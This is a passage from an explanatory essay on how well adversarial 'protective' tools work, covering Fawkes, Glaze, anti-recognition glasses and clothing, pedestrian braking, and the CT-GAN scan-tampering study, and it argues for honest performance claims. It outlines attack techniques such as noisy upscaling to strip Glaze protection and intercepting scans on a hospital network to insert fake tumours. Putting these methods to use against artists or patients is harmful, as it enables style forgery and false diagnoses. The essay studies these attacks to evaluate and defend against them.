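A company that knew about the tools could recognise their users even more reliably. Anyone could run the tools, so the researchers altered a set of public photographs and trained a model to treat each original and its altered copy as the same person. Users of the tools were then no harder to recognise than anyone else. A separate detector picked out altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall. Another plausible harm is that police could use such a detector to single out people trying to avoid recognition.

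A software update can't repair this kind of weakness, as it normally would, once a company has copied a photograph. The user can post a better-protected version but can't replace the company's copy, and the company can wait for a better model and run it on everything it has stored. When the researchers altered half of a user's pictures with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one, the model's error rate was only 6%, although the new version alone fooled the same model every time. A single unaltered picture, which a friend might post, also greatly reduced the protection.

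The protection therefore has to last as long as the face stays recognisable, which can be ten years or more. If there is a 20% chance each year that a new model defeats it, the chance that it survives ten years is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The 20% is invented, but any steady yearly risk compounds in the same way.

The experiment was limited to tidy celebrity pictures and one protected user at a time. The researchers knew of no working face-recognition system based on CLIP, and they did not repeat Fawkes's tests on the three commercial services. These limits do not affect the argument about stored copies, which also applies, by inference, to a protester in an adversarial shirt. The shirt may defeat the camera's software on the day, but anyone who keeps the recording can run newer software on it later.

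Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. This is evidence that people relied on it, though a download doesn't show that anyone altered a picture or posted more freely as a result. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that some careful people who would never have put their photographs online might now do so. That is plausible, but they did not survey users to find out.

### Artists and the dispute over Glaze

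Artists face a similar problem with image generators. A forger can fine-tune a generator (train it a little further) on a handful of an artist's pictures until it imitates the artist's style. Glaze, a tool from a team at the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a picture so that a model processes it as if it were in a different style. The paper that introduced it, *Glaze* (2023), reports more than 740,000 downloads by June 2023.

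In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested the protection tools Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the work of five historical and five living artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned an image generator on 18 protected pictures and had it make pictures from ten prompts. Five online workers compared each result with one from a generator trained on unprotected pictures. The workers should prefer the imitation made from protected art about half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

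Raters preferred the forgery made from Glaze-protected art 30% of the time, even though the forger had not tried to remove the protection. Glaze's own evaluation implied a rate of at most 10%. The researchers attribute the gap to small differences between their standard fine-tuning program and the one Glaze's developers used, and an artist cannot choose which program a forger uses.

The most effective removal method, "noisy upscaling", adds random noise to the picture and then uses a widely available program to clean and enlarge it. The median success rate across artists was above 40% for each tool. The method worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and living ones (43.5%).

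Hönig and colleagues conclude that forgers can easily get around all the existing protections. Their results support this for a forger willing to take an extra step, but a rate of 42% or 43% suggests that a little protection remained. They also report that choosing the best of four methods for each picture beat the imitation from unprotected art. A forger could realistically do this, but the comparison is uneven because the unprotected side had only one try. If four tries each had an independent 50% chance of winning, at least one would win 94% of the time. The judges weren't artists, because most artists the team contacted were reluctant to join a study exposing the tools' limits.

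In a published reply, Glaze's developers confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. They said it often damaged the picture, especially faces and textured art. After receiving the researchers' code, they acknowledged that it produced better pictures than their own reconstruction of the method. They also released version 2.1, with changes meant to resist noisy upscaling.

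The two teams disagree more about the implications. Glaze's developers took the paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none, and they compared Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful without being perfect. The comparison is only partly right, because an updated spam filter protects all future mail, while an updated Glaze protects new pictures but not the copies a forger already has. The developers say that artists will treat their pictures again as needed, but this wouldn't protect the existing copies.

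A tool that stops some forgers is still better than nothing for artists who must show their work online to earn a living, because they would post anyway, though it slightly damages the picture. The tool does harm when it persuades someone who would not otherwise have posted to do so.

Simple arithmetic shows when the second effect outweighs the first. Suppose u artists would post anyway, v artists post only because of the tool, and everyone faces the same risk of imitation. If the tool stops a share e of imitations, it prevents harm in proportion to u·e and adds harm in proportion to v·(1 − e). The two are equal when

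v / u = e / (1 − e).

If the tool stops 20% of imitations, it increases the total number of imitations once more than one artist posts because of it for every four who would have posted anyway. If it stops 80%, the total increases only when more than four new artists post for every one who would have posted anyway. This calculation leaves out the benefits of posting, and nobody has measured how many artists post because of the tool. An overstated claim leads more artists to post without making the tool more effective, so advertising alone can turn a slightly useful tool into a harmful one.

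### The state of protective tools in 2026

The evidence for newer tools is still limited. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of attacks used for protection, grades methods on three scales.

| Scale | Least demanding evidence | Middle | Most demanding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferability | Designers had full access to the target | Designers had access to shared parts | Designers had no access |
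| Adaptability | Fixed test conditions | Ordinary processing, such as compression | Someone who knows about the protection tries to remove it |
| Deployment readiness | Laboratory | Outside systems or human judges | Sustained use |

Their table lists 34 methods for stopping generators from editing or imitating a picture. The designers of 18 methods tested an informed attempt to remove the protection, but the grade records only that they ran the test, not whether the protection survived. Twenty-one methods have only laboratory evidence, and 13 have some evidence from outside the laboratory. For ten of those 13, the outside evidence comes only from people judging pictures. None of the 34 has evidence from sustained use.

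A tool's popularity does not raise its grade in the survey. Glaze has hundreds of thousands of users but receives "External Evaluation" for deployment and "Non-Adaptive" for adaptability. The survey's labels need careful reading, though. In its table of face-privacy tools, the deployment column mostly records where a tool runs, for example on the user's device before upload, so it does not show how well the tool has been tested.

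The survey recommends that researchers stop promising complete prevention and report how much effort it takes to defeat a protection. Telling an artist that an amateur can remove the protection in ten minutes would be more useful than reporting its success rate against a generator from 2022.

### Glasses and clothing on sale

In 2025 the online optician Zenni began selling ID Guard, a pinkish lens coating that reflects near-infrared light. Some face-recognition cameras use this light, which people cannot see. Help Net Security's *Zenni ID Guard disrupts unwanted infrared facial tracking* (2025) described the coating at its launch as "a shield for your face".

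404 Media's *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age* reports an independent test. The glasses blocked infrared light, blacked out the wearer's eyes in infrared photographs and prevented Face ID from unlocking an iPhone. But the outlet warned that someone could still photograph the wearer with a normal camera in daylight and probably find a match in a database.

Zenni's coating does what it is designed to do, but a buyer could still easily misjudge the product. Zenni tells customers that interference with Face ID is a good sign because it means the coating is working. This is true only for infrared systems. Trying to unlock a phone is the one test most buyers can do at home, but it gives no information about whether the product works against a police search using an ordinary photograph.

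Clothing has had less systematic testing. For Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a journalist walked past an Imou home security camera, first in ordinary clothes and then in products from several brands. She set off no alert in any of the garments from AntiAI Clothing or any of the four products from Yelo Pomelo. Clothing meant to hide people is rarely tested against a complete commercial product like this camera. The same garments failed against a program that recognises people by their pose.

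The review also tested Reflectacles, glasses that block, absorb or reflect infrared light. They defeated an iPhone's face recognition but did not stop the camera's human-detection alert. They would therefore suit a buyer who wants to avoid recognition but not one who wants to avoid detection.

The review involved one wearer and doesn't report the number of walks, so it supports only the claim that such clothing can fool that camera. Quartz's earlier article *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras* overstated the opposite claim in its headline, which the results for the garments in Mozilla's test contradict, at least for one camera.

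Some sellers are honest about the limits of their products. The founder of Cap_able, whose knitwear costs hundreds of dollars, told The New York Sun in *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology* that its garments could not stay protective forever. But a customer also needs to know when the protection has stopped. Schneier takes a stricter view in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*: "Without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology."

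### Clothing that a car might not see

A shirt that hides its wearer from a security camera might also hide them from a car's automatic braking system, since both may depend on software that finds people in images. The direct evidence comes from the simulated T-shirt collisions described earlier, which included no comparison with ordinary clothes. None of the studies described here tested an adversarial garment against a production car's emergency braking, so injury to a wearer is plausible but undocumented.

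Tests of ordinary clothing make the concern more credible. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published night-time tests of three cars using a pedestrian dummy. A Honda and a Mazda hit the dummy in most runs, including runs when it wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing. A Subaru avoided it in all but one run. Although nobody had designed the strips to fool a car, the results show that clothing can affect how a complete braking system performs, and that the effect differs between cars.

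A radar or other separate sensor may still detect a person whom the camera misses. A seller could test this by placing a dummy in front of several cars on a closed track, alternating the adversarial shirt with a plain one. Until someone runs this test, the sensible advice is to cover or remove the shirt near traffic.

### False alarms and false reassurance

Exaggerating a weak attack can also put people at risk. The same institute estimated in 2022 that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than similar cars without it. If that figure reflects the effect of automatic braking, a driver who switches it off after watching a video of a fooled car raises their expected rate of pedestrian crashes by about 37% (1 / 0.73 = 1.37). An attack that few people will meet would rarely justify that added risk. It is unknown whether such videos lead anyone to switch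 automatic braking off, so this harm too is only plausible.

The opposite mistake happens when a manufacturer tests a weak attack, sees it fail and concludes that the product is safe. A better version of the attack may still succeed, as the redesigned stop-sign attacks did on the simulated car.

The value of a failed attack depends on how often that attack would have succeeded against a vulnerable product. Suppose a manufacturer thinks there is a 30% chance that its product is vulnerable. If the tester's attack would expose only 20% of vulnerable products, the chance after a clean test is

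(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 26%.

If the attack would expose 90% of them, the same clean result lowers the chance to 4%. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a test report that contains only the words "no successful attacks". The report should also include how long the attackers had, what access they had, and whether the same methods had broken comparable products.

### Altered scans in a hospital

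*CT-GAN* (Mirsky et al., 2019), the best-known medical example, trained a model to add convincing signs of lung cancer to CT scans or remove real ones. Three radiologists who did not know about the attack diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and found no cancer in 94% of those with tumours removed. After learning of the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed in a second, smaller set. The alterations also fooled a lung-cancer screening program.

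The hospital part of the study tested whether an intruder could reach the images in that hospital. With the hospital's permission, a researcher connected a small computer to the radiology network and intercepted scans on their way from the scanner. The radiologists' diagnoses came from a separate reading exercise, in which no patient's care depended on the answer.

It would therefore be wrong to say that the attack caused 99% of patients in a hospital to receive a false cancer diagnosis. Before treating anyone, a doctor might compare earlier scans, order another one or take a tissue sample. These steps would catch many false tumours, although a biopsy carries its own risks. They would help less when a tumour has been removed from a scan, because a clean scan gives the doctor little reason to look again. The study documents no injured patient, but it does justify encrypting scans and digitally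 signing them at the scanner, a fairly cheap precaution that would let the hospital detect changes.

### What the law requires of a performance claim

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Claims about health or safety generally need competent and reliable scientific evidence. The FTC considers the impression that the whole advertisement gives to a reasonable customer, so a disclaimer at the bottom may not correct a misleading headline.

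In December 2024 the FTC applied these rules to a claim about resisting attacks. It accused IntelliVision, a maker of face-recognition software, of lacking adequate evidence that photographs or videos could not trick its product. The company settled, and the order bars it from making claims about the software's effectiveness without competent and reliable testing. The same reasoning should apply to a company that sells the attack. European Union consumer law also forbids misleading claims, and courts and authorities can require a trader to produce evidence for its factual claims.

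An advertisement can be hard to judge as a whole. Zenni, for example, advertises an "Instant Privacy Shield" and uses the slogan "Pink Means Protected". Further down the same page, it says that results may vary and that it does not guarantee anonymity or total protection from surveillance. It also makes customers responsible for obeying laws against wearing masks. The fine print is accurate and useful, but a customer who buys because of the slogans may never read it.

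The legal position of researchers is less clear than that of sellers. Advertising law mainly covers commercial claims, so it applies to a shop page selling an adversarial pattern but usually not to a paper that exaggerates how well the pattern works. US product-liability law can also require a seller to warn of foreseeable dangers, but how it applies to free software from a university is much less settled. Rules also vary by state and country.

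### Warnings for a protective tool

Glaze's website is a fairly good model of how to warn users about a tool's limits. It says that Glaze is not a permanent solution, that future methods may expose art that artists have already protected, and that the tool does little for styles a generator already knows. It also names two published attacks and links to the developers' responses. But higher up, the page says that adding noise does not break Glaze. Hönig and colleagues found that noise alone weakened the versions they tested, and noisy upscaling starts by adding noise. Developers should correct the main claim as well as put a warning below it.

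A person deciding whether to rely on a tool needs at least the following, next to the price or the download button:

1. The exact systems it defeated, with versions and the date of the last test.
2. How often it failed, including the results for the people or pictures it protected least.
3. What it does not affect, such as ordinary photographs in the case of infrared-blocking glasses.
4. Whether failure is reversible. A photo tool should tell users not to post anything that they would keep private without it.
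5. Known physical and legal risks, including traffic and laws against face coverings.
6. How the maker will tell users when someone breaks the protection.

For the invented doorway-camera trial in the section on counting successes, the label might read: "We tested this shirt on 36 adults and one model of doorway camera. It hid 11 of the adults on all four walks and failed to hide 9 of them on any walk. We have not tested it on other cameras or near vehicles. Do not rely on it if being seen could put you in danger."
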